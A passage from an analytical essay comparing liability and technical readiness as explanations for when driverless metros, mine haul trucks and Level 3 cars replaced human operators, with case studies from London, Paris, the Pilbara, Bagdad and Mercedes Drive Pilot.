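The list of requirements is much longer for a train without an attendant. Under the British guidance, the train must not leave a platform until the system has confirmed that every door is closed, no alarm is active, and nothing is in the gap beside the train or on the track ahead. Platform doors are the usual solution, but the guidance also accepts sensors. Nuremberg's metro uses cameras and radar at its platforms to stop the train if someone falls onto the track, according to Fraunhofer's *Safe and driverless public transport*. Under the British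 guidance, the train must also brake by itself if it derails. Passengers must be able to speak to the control room from every carriage, and the evacuation plan must work at least as well as it would with staff aboard.

The guidance requires the whole system to be at least as safe as a railway with drivers and signallers. Meeting that standard is nearly the same as being technically ready, so a British railway gets permission largely by proving that it is ready.

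### Driverless metros

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations. A driver in the cab closed the doors and pressed the buttons to start the train, and drivers on the line still do much the same job. In 1981 Kobe, in Japan, opened the Port Liner, whose trains needed no staff aboard. It is a small railway on rubber tyres, which may be why Fraunhofer calls the metro in Lille, in northern France, the first driverless metro. Unattended trains began running there in 1983.

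These were new lines. Conversions of old lines test the claim better, because the city and the railway stay the same when the driver is removed. Line 1 in Paris dates from 1900. The city's transport company spent €600 million on automating it, according to Railway Technology, and ran the first driverless trains in 2011 and the last trains with drivers at the end of 2012.

Work to automate line 4 of the Paris metro began in 2016. Trains with and without drivers shared the track from September 2022 until December 2023, when the line became fully automatic. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* reports that service at peak hours rose from 91% to 102% of its target, and that trespassing on the track stopped in 2024 after the company installed platform doors. RATP Dev belongs to the group that runs the Paris metro and sells its expertise abroad, so it has an interest in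 presenting conversions favourably. It advises offering drivers other jobs, such as supervising, maintenance or driving on another line, before conversion work starts.

In 2000, 13 cities had an unattended metro line. By the end of 2018, 42 cities had 64 such lines, with a total length of 1,026 km, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) by UITP, the international association of public transport companies and authorities. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counted 60 cities with unattended lines, which totalled 2,279 km. These lines made up 14% of the world's 831 metro lines, or about 116.

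China opened another 426 km in 2024 (Hou, Feng and colleagues, *Overview of Urban Rail Transit Operations in Chinese Mainland China in 2024*, 2025), and Riyadh's six new lines add 176 km (Gulf News, *List*, 2025). Together, these bring the world total to about 2,900 km, not counting openings elsewhere.

### Why London Underground kept its drivers

London has had automatic driving for almost sixty years, but every Underground train still has a driver. In 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called for driverless trains so that London would no longer be a prisoner of the unions. In 2021 the government gave emergency funding to Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, and required it to make progress towards converting at least one line to GoA 3, if a viable business case existed.

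TfL had already examined full automation in an internal business case in August 2020, which leaked that autumn. Converting the whole network would cost over £7 billion, according to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*. Extra revenue and lower running costs would recover only about a fifth of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion.

Much of the difficulty is in London's tunnels. *Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020) summarises the leaked document's comparison with Line 1 in Paris, which runs in shallow, two-track tunnels, with stations close together and mostly straight platforms. London's deep lines run in narrow, single-track tunnels with no walkway, and some stations are far apart. TfL therefore expected to keep an attendant on each train, which would cancel most of the savings on staff. The alternative is to widen the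 tunnels, which London's deputy mayor for transport told the city's assembly would come at "enormous scale and cost" (Barnet Post, 2022).

Platforms are also a problem. Many curve, which leaves gaps beside the train and makes platform doors hard to fit. Bull, in *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train*, gives the example of Turnham Green, where District and Piccadilly line trains may have to share a platform but have their doors in different places, so platform doors could line up with only one of the two.

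On a rough calculation, savings on wages probably could not justify the expense. In 2020 a driver earned at least £55,000 a year, according to FulhamSW6's *Leaked Report Says Driverless Tube Trains Unviable*. If the Underground has about 3,500 drivers, removing all of them would save some £190 million a year. Recovering £7 billion would then take 36 years, even without interest, and far longer if attendants replaced the drivers.

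The unions oppose driverless trains, but TfL's own figures were already unfavourable to conversion before any strike over it. Union strength also gave Johnson a reason to want automation. Bull thinks this reason is mistaken because attendants, station staff and controllers can strike too, as attendants on the Docklands Light Railway have. Underground drivers went on strike again on 26 November 2026, but that dispute was over a four-day working week (Xinhua's *Tube drivers in London begin 24-hour strike* (2026)).

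The unions' argument about safety deserves more weight. In March 2012 a small child fell between a train and the platform at Finchley Road station, on the semi-automatic Jubilee line. The automatic equipment indicated that the train could leave, but the driver made a last visual check and saw a hand. A manager at London Underground replied that a driverless network would be designed differently, so the incident was not a fair basis for comparison. The incident is evidence that the Jubilee line as it stood was not ready to lose its drivers, but we can infer little from it about a line with platform doors.

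The law does not forbid unattended trains in London, though the regulator would have to accept the case for their safety. In 2023 a feasibility study for TfL found no insurmountable technical or operational barrier, but it estimated that conversion would take about a decade and that staff would remain on every train for the foreseeable future. The transport blogger CLondoner92 (2026) summarises this study in *The Funding Challenges Preventing the Original Launch Dates for the New Tube* and quotes TfL's May 2026 statement that it has no plans for driverless trains on any line. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, said the government-led work had put the cost at billions of pounds per line (CiTTi Magazine).

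The Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 without drivers' cabs, and the Office of Rail and Road considers it technically capable of running at GoA 4, but an attendant still rides on every train. Its platforms have no doors, and Bull reports that the regulator would require them if the railway were built today. As the trains have filled up, attendants on the busiest stretches have begun to work from the front control panel. Without doors, the crowded platforms are probably not ready for unattended trains.

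### AutoHaul, a private freight railway

The mining company Rio Tinto runs about 1,700 km of its own railway in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, to carry iron ore from 16 mines to two ports in trains 2.4 km long. In 2012 it announced a plan to automate the trains by 2015, but the project, called AutoHaul, took three years longer than planned.

Rio Tinto's trains began to run in autonomous mode early in 2017, at first with drivers aboard. By March 2018 they ran about 65% of their total distance in this mode, according to Engineering News' *Rio gets accreditation for AutoHaul*. Australia's rail safety regulator approved driverless operation that May. On 10 July a driverless train carrying 28,000 tonnes of ore travelled 280 km from Tom Price to the port of Cape Lambert, while staff in Perth, more than 1,500 km away, monitored it (Rio Tinto, 2018). The company finished the rollout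 in December.

The first driverless delivery came less than two months after permission, which followed more than a year of supervised running. Software readiness explains most of this timing. Rio Tinto also had a good commercial reason to proceed, since a driverless train doesn't have to stop to change drivers on a long journey. It planned to retrain and redeploy its drivers, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

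Few safety results have been published for AutoHaul. In June 2019 the Western Australian Government's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul* cited more than three million kilometres of safe autonomous travel. But Rio Tinto had already reported that distance in May 2018, before the first driverless delivery. Those kilometres are evidence that the software could drive the trains, but not that the trains were as safe with nobody aboard.

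Rio Tinto owns the mines, the track and the trains, so it bears most of the cost of a derailment whether or not the train has a driver. The same is true of its neighbour BHP. In November 2018 a BHP driver stepped down to inspect a stopped ore train, and the train rolled away without him for 92 km until controllers deliberately derailed it. BHP dismissed the driver but had to bear the loss of the train.

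### Who pays for a train accident

A passenger railway can't pass much of the cost to its drivers either. In May 2015 an Amtrak driver in Philadelphia took a curve at more than twice the speed limit, and eight people died in the derailment. Prosecutors charged the driver, whom a jury acquitted in 2022, but the company compensated the victims, as Uber did after the crash in Arizona. Amtrak agreed to pay $265 million. American law also caps the total a railway must pay passengers after one accident, whether or not a human was driving.

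Without a driver, the railway remains the obvious party to sue. Depending on its contracts, it might recover part of any damages from the supplier of the signalling or the software, which would make removing the driver slightly more attractive.

Prussia made railways strictly liable in 1838, long before trains could be automated. Germany's Liability Act still makes a railway pay for deaths and injuries in its operation unless force majeure caused them, so a victim's basic claim is the same with or without a driver. Strict liability is capped for each victim, who must prove fault to recover more. A driver's error may be easier to prove than a software flaw, so removing the driver could slightly reduce what the railway pays in the worst cases.

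The same act covers Nuremberg's metro, which has run driverless trains since 2008, and the national railway Deutsche Bahn, which keeps drivers on its passenger trains. The liability rules therefore can't explain the difference between them.

Injured railway workers in the United States are not covered by ordinary workers' compensation. Instead, the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 lets them sue the railway for full damages if they can show that it was negligent. Their own carelessness usually reduces the award but does not rule it out. A railway that runs trains without drivers avoids injury claims from drivers, so on this point liability favours automation.

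### Drivers on the main lines

American freight railways have nevertheless kept two people on most trains, usually a driver and a conductor. Crews of four or five were common until the late twentieth century, when the railways negotiated smaller crews with the unions. Union agreements then kept the second person aboard. The Federal Railroad Administration, the national regulator, proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying the evidence did not justify it. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021.

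In April 2024 the agency issued a rule that requires at least two crew members, with exceptions and a procedure for approving smaller crews. Railways challenged it in court. They have wanted smaller crews for years, which suggests that they did not keep the second person to limit their liability.

European main lines have mostly tested automatic driving with the driver still in the cab. Thameslink trains began to drive themselves through central London in 2018. In 2021 Deutsche Bahn and Siemens demonstrated automatic suburban trains in Hamburg. A driver stayed aboard to supervise, but the train could turn round at a terminus with nobody on it. Fraunhofer reports that legal hurdles still prevented driverless passenger trains on Germany's main lines, though it expected them within five years. It says metros went first because their networks are simpler, their trains are usually identical, and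 tunnels keep most outside influences away.

### Control of the track

The railway pays for most accidents in all these cases, so liability does not explain why some railways removed their drivers and others kept them. The best single explanation is whether one organisation controls the whole line and can adapt it at a reasonable cost. A new metro can have straight platforms, identical trains and wide tunnels from the start. Rio Tinto controls its own track and carries no passengers. A main line has level crossings, trespassers, and trains of many ages and owners, so changing one company's trains isn't enough.

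London's Elizabeth line allows this explanation to be considered separately from the age of the tunnels, because its central section opened in 2022 with new tunnels and platform doors. That section doesn't have the obstacles that make the older lines expensive to convert. But its trains continue onto the main line towards Reading, Heathrow and Shenfield, and the Barnet Post reported that this connection ruled out driverless operation. TfL is responsible for the service on both the central section and the main line.

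Control of the track is mostly a matter of technical readiness, because a railway can pay to change the conditions in which its trains run. Paris spent €600 million to make line 1 ready for driverless trains, but TfL judged the same change too expensive in London. Cost therefore affects when a line becomes ready as well as what happens once it is. This explanation fits American freight crews less well, because union agreements and regulation have kept a second person aboard even where railways believed one was enough.

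Trains are evidence against the broad claim that liability decides when operators are removed, but they fit the break-even model's narrower prediction about employees. That prediction should also hold for Rio Tinto's driverless mine trucks. It does not settle what happens when the person at the controls is a customer.

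## Mining: haul trucks without drivers

Haul trucks at surface mines carry material from an excavator to a crusher or waste heap. The largest carry more than 300 tonnes. One company usually controls the roads, the trucks and the workforce, so it bears most of the cost of an accident whether or not the truck has a driver. The driving is also easier to automate because the roads are closed to the public and the trucks repeat the same routes all day. Mines are therefore likely to remove drivers early whether liability or technical readiness decides. The most useful evidence comes from mines, or parts of mines, where one company bears most of the cost of an accident but the driving is hard to automate, or the reverse.

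### How a driverless truck finds its way

An autonomous haulage system uses a digital map of the mine's roads, intersections, loading points and dumps. Each truck finds its position by satellite and follows a set course on the map. A dispatch computer sends the truck to an excavator and then to a dump, and coordinates its path with other trucks' paths. The truck stops if it detects an obstacle or loses its radio connection.

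Other vehicles in the area must carry equipment that broadcasts their position, and the system keeps a "safety bubble" around each one that the trucks may not enter. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that Fortescue, an Australian iron ore company, admits only specially fitted vehicles and trained staff. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, robots clean the solar panels that power the communication towers. The robots' maker told S&P Global (2023) that mines have to restrict production to let people into the pit.

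Human controllers in a command centre still watch the trucks, change their routes and send help when one gets stuck. The Chinese supplier CiDi reports that some mines have about one supervisor for every 100 trucks, according to Charles Pitts in the trade magazine Skillings.

### From the first fleets to thousands of trucks

The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu introduced its system commercially in 2008. Its American rival Caterpillar followed in 2013 with fleets at Jimblebar and at Fortescue's Solomon mine. By May 2023 there were nearly 1,600 autonomous haul trucks in the world, 975 of them in Australia. Chinese coal mines then expanded their fleets very quickly. The analytics company GlobalData tracks the numbers, which Mining Technology reports for 2024 and 2025 and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) updates for China:

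| Country | July 2024 | July 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Australia | 927 | 1,024 | – |
| Canada | – | 344 | – |
| Chile | – | 208 | – |
| World | 2,080 | 3,832 | – |

These figures include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025). They therefore overstate how many trucks run without drivers. But fleets have grown faster than forecasters expected. In 2025 Mining Technology projected close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, and these four countries already have 5,419 if Australia, Canada and Chile have only kept their 2025 fleets.

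By July 2025, Caterpillar, Komatsu and two Chinese makers, Tonly and LGMG, had supplied 88% of the trucks. A year later Tonly led, followed by LGMG, Komatsu and Caterpillar. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck in April 2026. Two Chinese software suppliers report higher totals. CiDi had shipped over 1,900 trucks by June, and EACON's system was on more than 3,500 by September, according to Skillings. EACON fits its software to other makers' trucks, so adding these totals would count some trucks twice.

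### Converting the Bagdad mine

In October 2023, Freeport-McMoRan and Caterpillar announced a full conversion to autonomous haulage at Bagdad, Freeport-McMoRan's copper mine in Arizona. In Caterpillar's *Agreement includes 33 Cat® 793 trucks being converted to autonomous haulage* (2023), the companies said they expected better safety, lower emissions and 10,000 fewer hours of idling a year.

Freeport-McMoRan had to prepare its Bagdad mine before driverless trucks could run there. It widened roads, upgraded the communications network and built a command centre. *Infrastructure Improvements Nearing Completion for Bagdad Autonomous Project* (2025) describes two tunnels that let light vehicles avoid the driverless zone, and a simulator in which staff practised driving a pickup among driverless trucks. The company planned to start in February 2025 with two trucks in an isolated area, to check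 that they stopped for obstructions and kept to their routes and speeds. Four trucks would then work in a reserved part of the pit, and more would follow if that went well.

By May, 15 trucks were running without drivers, and by August all 33 driverless trucks were running. Seven trucks with drivers worked in a separate area until the end of the year. The driverless fleet had moved 50 million tons by the spring of 2026, according to Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026).

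Freeport had promised that no driver would lose a job. By September 2025 it had moved 217 drivers to other roles, according to Inspenet's *Baghdad becomes first U.S. mine with 100% autonomous transport*. Some now operate shovels and others support the autonomous system. The promise probably reduced the kind of worker resistance that had delayed the removal of flight engineers and train crews.

Preparing the site took about sixteen months, but going from the first tests to a full driverless fleet took only about six. Freeport removed its drivers almost as soon as it had evidence that the trucks worked at Bagdad.

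### Who pays for an accident at a mine

Most people near a haul truck are at work, so workers' compensation covers most injuries. It pays an injured employee's medical costs and part of their lost wages without proof of fault, and the employer funds it, usually through insurance. In exchange, employees in Arizona and most other American states normally can't sue their employer. Australian law varies more. Western Australia lets workers sue their employer for negligence only if they have a permanent impairment of at least 15%, while Queensland has no such threshold. In all these places, the mining company or its insurer pays whether a driver or a computer was steering.

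An injured worker can often still sue the truck's maker, and has more reason to do so if the maker's software was driving. Removing the driver could therefore shift a little of the cost of injuries from the mine to the maker. An indemnity in their contract may shift it back, but mines and makers rarely publish their contracts.

The driver is also a likely victim. In November 2024 a driver at an American mine died when the ground gave way and his truck fell down an embankment, according to *November 5, 2024 Fatality*, a report by the federal mine safety regulator, MSHA. With an empty cab, the same fall would have destroyed the truck without killing a driver. In the break-even model, removing the driver barely changes the company's share of liability but reduces the expected harm, so liability gives the company a reason to do it.

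Companies seem to reason this way. After haul trucks with drivers collided at the Saraji coal mine in Queensland, the mine's owner, BHP Mitsubishi Alliance, said the accident showed a need to automate faster, according to the Australian safety magazine AMSJ. The company would have had little reason to respond this way if it valued its drivers mainly as people to blame.

Those who run the mine can also be held criminally responsible. Since 2022, Western Australian law has allowed prison sentences of up to 20 years for causing a worker's death through certain serious breaches of safety duties. It also bars companies from insuring against fines for safety breaches. Keeping people away from trucks reduces the risk of criminal liability too.

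### Western Australia's code of practice

Western Australia had driverless trucks for several years before it had rules written for them, though the state's general mine safety law applied from the start. In 2015 its Department of Mines and Petroleum added a code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, which mining companies, manufacturers and officials had drafted together.

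The code describes automation as "a commercial decision" for the company, but a mine that introduces autonomous vehicles must submit a plan to the regulator showing that it can manage the risks. The controls should make the mine at least as safe as one with drivers, even if communications fail. This standard is close to the definition of technical readiness, although it applies to the whole mine, not just the truck.

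The code divides the safety work between the system's builders and the mining company. The builders should test the system and tell the mine about any remaining risks. The mining company should assess its own site, train its staff, separate people from trucks where possible and investigate incidents. It must report a truck that moves without a command or fails to stop when commanded to, but not one that fails to start.

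A company may depart from the code if its own method is at least as safe. Courts can use the code as evidence of what was known about a hazard, so a company that ignored it would find it harder to defend its precautions. A senior state inspector later told a mining conference that regulators encourage the move towards mines that nobody has to enter. Companies therefore had to prepare to get permission, but getting it was not a serious obstacle to removing drivers.

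### The safety record

Caterpillar's *Milestone* (2022) reports that trucks using the company's system had travelled nearly 200 million km since 2013 with no lost-time injuries. A lost-time injury usually keeps someone off work for at least a shift, so the claim does not rule out minor injuries. In 2014 a driverless truck at Jimblebar, one of Caterpillar's first two sites, collided with a water cart and slightly injured the cart's driver.

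According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a controller had directed the truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The cart's display showed the truck's path, but the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck would go. The truck detected the cart too late to stop from about 40 km/h. The regulator's report doesn't record whether the driver missed work, so Caterpillar's claim may be literally true, but it doesn't mean that the trucks have hurt no one.

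Regulators have investigated other cases in which nobody was hurt. In 2019 two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar after one slid on a wet road. The state's code contained little guidance on heavy rain beyond general advice to stop work in bad weather, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub*.

The closest call came in or before May 2021, when a communications trailer failed at a mine in Western Australia and two trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact. The trucks themselves were still connected, but staff assumed they were not and sent two workers to drive them away. When staff deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles, its safety bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns and drove off as the workers were about to board. One worker got into a cab and took control, while the other moved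 out of the way.

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2025) lists the workers' attempt to board among the direct causes, but it also lists weak backup communications and the trucks' failure to detect a person beside them. Even with no driver, workers on the ground could still take some of the blame.

A similar failure at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland in August 2023 ended in a collision. When communications dropped out, an excavator operator lowered the bucket and climbed out of the cab. As the operator was climbing back in, the connection returned and a waiting truck reversed into the excavator. Queensland's chief coal inspector found no defect in the equipment and told Australia's Mining Monthly that the mining company was responsible for having effective safety systems. The miners' union wanted clearer rules on restarting machines, and a ban on moving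 vehicles while anyone is on the ground nearby.

Drivers cause accidents too. In the first eight months of 2023, Queensland's coal mines reported 25 potentially serious incidents that involved a driver briefly falling asleep and 31 that involved distraction, according to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023). Dump truck drivers made up 80% of those who fell asleep. In July 2026, a passenger in a light vehicle died in a collision with a driver-operated haul truck at Queensland's Peak Downs mine.

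These counts don't give accident rates, because the regulators don't say how many hours each kind of truck worked. The first independent evaluation, the doctoral thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), appeared twelve years after the first commercial fleets. In a well-run closed zone, driverless trucks are probably at least as safe as trucks with drivers, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

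### Separating liability from readiness

Excavators are a good comparison because they work in the same pits as the trucks, for the same employers and under the same liability regime. Australia's Mining Monthly reported that, as of 2024, no manufacturer had successfully automated loading, so excavators still needed someone in the cab. Mines kept those operators while removing drivers from the trucks, which could work without them.

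The Salobo copper mine in Brazil has a similar split. Pitts reports that 19 Komatsu trucks run there without drivers, while the Caterpillar trucks still have drivers. The owner pays for accidents involving either make, so liability can't explain the difference. Komatsu's system works only with its own trucks, and adding a second system would require more training and a more complicated control room.

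The timing also favours technical readiness over liability as the explanation. Mining companies were paying for their workers' injuries long before 2008, but they kept drivers in haul trucks until the technology arrived. China has required employers to fund no-fault insurance for work injuries since 2004, and its fleet of autonomous trucks grew almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2026. Cheaper equipment and the government's promotion of automated coal mines are more likely causes of that growth than a twenty-year-old liability rule.

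Mines that use contractors provide a weaker test of whether liability decides when drivers are removed. Norton Gold Fields owns the Havana Pit gold mine in Western Australia, Thiess does the mining, and EACON supplied the system for six driverless trucks. An accident there could lead to a dispute among the three companies, and a contractor's employee may be able to sue the mine's owner where the owner's own employee could not. The companies still removed the drivers, but only six trucks are involved, and an indemnity could have settled in advance which company would pay.

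Mines that held back from automating mostly had practical reasons. The Western Australian code warns that complex ore bodies may be hard to mine autonomously. Fleet size also mattered, because roads, radio networks and control rooms are expensive even for a small fleet. Caterpillar said in 2022 that the early adopters each had more than 70 trucks, but that mines with fewer than 15 could now use the system profitably. Small mines could automate without a change in liability law once systems were cheaper.

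Driverless trucks can save a mine a lot of money. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2018 each of its autonomous trucks worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, at about 15% lower cost. Freeport's Bagdad mine had 217 drivers for about 40 trucks, or more than five drivers to keep each truck running day and night. If a driver costs $100,000 a year, that is over $500,000 a year per truck. But Freeport saves this money only where it would otherwise have hired someone else for the drivers' new jobs.

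By comparison, suppose each truck has one serious accident every hundred years, at a cost of $10 million, for an expected cost of $100,000 per truck each year. Even if removing the driver shifted this entire cost to the company, the company would still save money as long as the automation cost less than $400,000 per truck each year.

The decision to remove drivers may still have been easier because liability fell mostly on the mining company, which had few outsiders to compensate or negotiate with. Driverless taxis reached public roads years later, but cities have both harder traffic and more people who could be hurt, so we can't tell from the delay alone whether technical difficulty or liability mattered.

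## Private cars: who answers when the driver looks away

The pilots, train drivers and truck drivers in the earlier cases worked for the company that decided whether to keep them. The driver of a private car is usually a customer, and the carmaker decides whether the driver has to watch the road. The driver does this for free and carries insurance that pays for many crashes, so liability should affect the decision more here than in aviation, rail or mining.

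### From Level 2 to Level 3

At Level 2, the carmaker can often blame a crash on the driver's failure to supervise. At Level 3, a driver who looks away with the carmaker's permission can hardly be negligent for missing a hazard, so the victim's lawyer has more reason to pursue the carmaker. But a driver who ignores a request to take over is still at fault.

The maker already bears some liability before this step, and its share then rises, but it does not take on all of it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in Robohub's *Why Tesla's purported liability 'fix' is technically and legally questionable* (2015), lists parties who might share the liability for a single crash: an owner who neglected maintenance, a driver who misused the system, a maker that gave poor warnings, and the suppliers of a bad sensor or a wrong map.

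For private cars, *w* in the break-even model is the extra amount customers will pay to stop watching the road, minus the cost of the equipment that makes this safe. The maker gains from Level 3 only if *w* exceeds the rise in its expected accident costs, *s0·p0·H − s1·p1·H*.

Level 3 is also much harder technically. A Level 2 car can rely on its driver in an emergency, but a Level 3 car has to cope until the driver has looked up and understood the situation. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, allows 10 seconds for this, according to Bergmann's lecture slides on liability, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In 10 seconds a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h. A maker may therefore stay at Level 2 to avoid liability or because its system isn't ready.

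### Two UN rules

Many countries, though not the United States or China, approve cars under technical rules that a United Nations body writes in Geneva. Regulation 157, which covers Level 3, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h when it took effect in January 2021, and now allows up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. Regulation 171, which covers supervised systems, allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the car initiates, but the car must monitor the driver constantly.

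The two rules differ most in what a country has to do next. According to S&P Global, each country must write Level 3 into its own law before anyone can use it there, and only a few, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so. A supervised system leaves the driver responsible, so regulators face fewer legal hurdles and a maker can sell it widely once it is approved.

S&P Global attributes this difference to liability, saying that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above. That is too simple for Germany, given its law on owners and insurers. The two rules also make the claim hard to test, because a maker that moves from Regulation 171 to Regulation 157 takes on more liability and, at the same time, can no longer get permission as easily.

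### Mercedes Drive Pilot

Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from March 2021, but Mercedes was the first to win approval under the UN rule, when the KBA approved its Drive Pilot system in December 2021. Mercedes-Benz (2021) said drivers could now read, shop online or watch videos during the trip.

In Germany the system at first worked only at up to 60 km/h, which on a motorway mostly means in a traffic jam. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h. Mercedes counted about 13,100 km of suitable motorway, according to DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*, and the S-Class saloon that first offered the system cost at least €126,830. S&P Global puts the price of such Level 3 equipment at €6,000 to €7,000.

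Drive Pilot reached the United States in late 2023. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reports that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, by day, in good weather and between clear lane markings. Customers paid $2,500 a year for it.

Mercedes attracted most attention by promising to accept blame for crashes, though reports differed on which ones. In March 2022 *Road & Track* reported that the company would take full legal responsibility whenever Drive Pilot was active. A crash would be "Mercedes' problem, not yours", the magazine wrote, a line that Pixel Envy's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Automated Driving Systems* quotes with approval. *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (Hope, 2022) reported only that Mercedes would accept blame if a fault in the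 system caused the accident.

The narrower promise added little, because product liability law already requires a manufacturer to pay when a defect in its product causes a crash. The wider one would also cover crashes in which the system worked as designed. But an announcement can't take away a victim's right to sue the driver. To protect the driver fully, Mercedes would have had to sign an indemnity and pay such claims itself. Lawyers writing in Carrier Management (2022), an American insurance magazine, called the commitment "practically illusory" for American consumers and insurers.

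Volvo had similarly promised in 2015 to accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode. It has still not sold a car whose driver may look away, so a maker's willingness to accept liability is not enough to bring such a car to market.

News broke in January 2026 that the updated S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. Mercedes instead offered MB.Drive Assist Pro, which can drive through city streets but needs the driver to watch throughout.

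### Why Mercedes and BMW went back to supervision

Mercedes gave commercial reasons. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company did not want to sell a system that offered customers little benefit when a better one would arrive in two or three years. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that it had reassessed regulation in the United States, where a maker has to certify a Level 3 system state by state. Dnistran adds that Drive Pilot was very expensive to build.

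BMW is dropping its Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series for similar reasons. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand for Level 3 was too weak to make it profitable. S&P Global reports that BMW's supervised system drives hands-free at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its own Level 3 program in 2025, citing cost, difficult validation and limited buyer interest.

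None of these companies named liability as its main reason, though a company might prefer not to. But S&P Global lists liability among the main causes of the retreat, along with high development costs and regulation.

A rough calculation suggests that everyday liability was small compared with the $2,500 a year Mercedes charged for Drive Pilot. Suppose insurers paid $800 a year for other people's claims against the average car, and Drive Pilot did a tenth of the driving. If it drove as safely as a person, Mercedes would take on about $80 a year in claims, or $240 if juries awarded three times as much against a carmaker.

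A rare, very large verdict is harder to price. In 2025 a jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, which equals the revenue from about 97,000 yearly Drive Pilot subscriptions. A car that never exceeds 40 mph is less likely to kill anyone, but a cautious legal department might still worry about a verdict that large.

The timing also gives little support to the liability explanation. Mercedes launched and withdrew Drive Pilot under largely the same liability rules. Stricter European product liability rules, which expressly cover software, apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and they may have influenced the withdrawal. But Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which would go on sale under those stricter rules. The main additions the new system still needs are backup systems for steering, braking and power.

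Liability could have had an indirect effect. S&P Global attributes the narrow operating conditions of both German systems partly to the makers' liability while the system drives. If Mercedes kept Drive Pilot slow because it would have to pay for crashes, liability helped cause the weak demand. The UN rule explains the original 60 km/h limit, but not why Mercedes stopped at 95 km/h when the rule allowed 130. Mercedes may have feared liability, or its sensors may not have had enough range. I know of no public evidence that settles this.

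### Tesla's supervised systems

Tesla has kept the driver responsible from the start. When Elon Musk introduced Autopilot in 2015, he said drivers could not "abdicate responsibility", though he expected that to come later, according to *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?*

Smith thought it was silly to suggest, as some headlines did that year, that Tesla had solved its liability problem by making the driver start each automated lane change. He wrote that a driver might go a long way without changing lanes and stop paying attention, and that crash victims would then point to better ways of monitoring drivers, such as eye tracking. Lawyers later made almost the same argument against Tesla in court.

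Tesla's current system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), handles city streets as well as highways, but the driver must still watch the road. Yet when someone on X asked Musk whether they could text while using the latest software, he replied, "Yes, depending on the context of surrounding traffic."

California's Department of Motor Vehicles objected to Tesla's marketing and threatened to suspend its dealer licence, and Tesla gave up the Autopilot name, according to newmobility.news' *Tesla facing a legal flood on accident cases with automated driving?* (2026). Tesla also withdrew the Autosteer function from American versions of the Model 3 and Model Y, although the regulator had not demanded this.

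In 2026 Musk predicted that customers' cars would drive unsupervised by the fourth quarter, once it was legal. TechYes (2026) expected questions about liability to delay this. Tesla already runs some of its own taxis unsupervised, with no customer at the wheel to blame. This fits the prediction that companies will remove employees as supervisors before customers, but the taxis also have an easier task because they stay within parts of a few cities.

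### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, and valued the victims' losses at $129 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages. In total, Tesla owed almost twice the victims' losses, although the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee.

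The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber, which supports Tesla, replies that none of these was standard in 2019. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that braking for objects beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. It warns that makers will abandon new safety technology if courts hold them liable for drivers as reckless as McGee.

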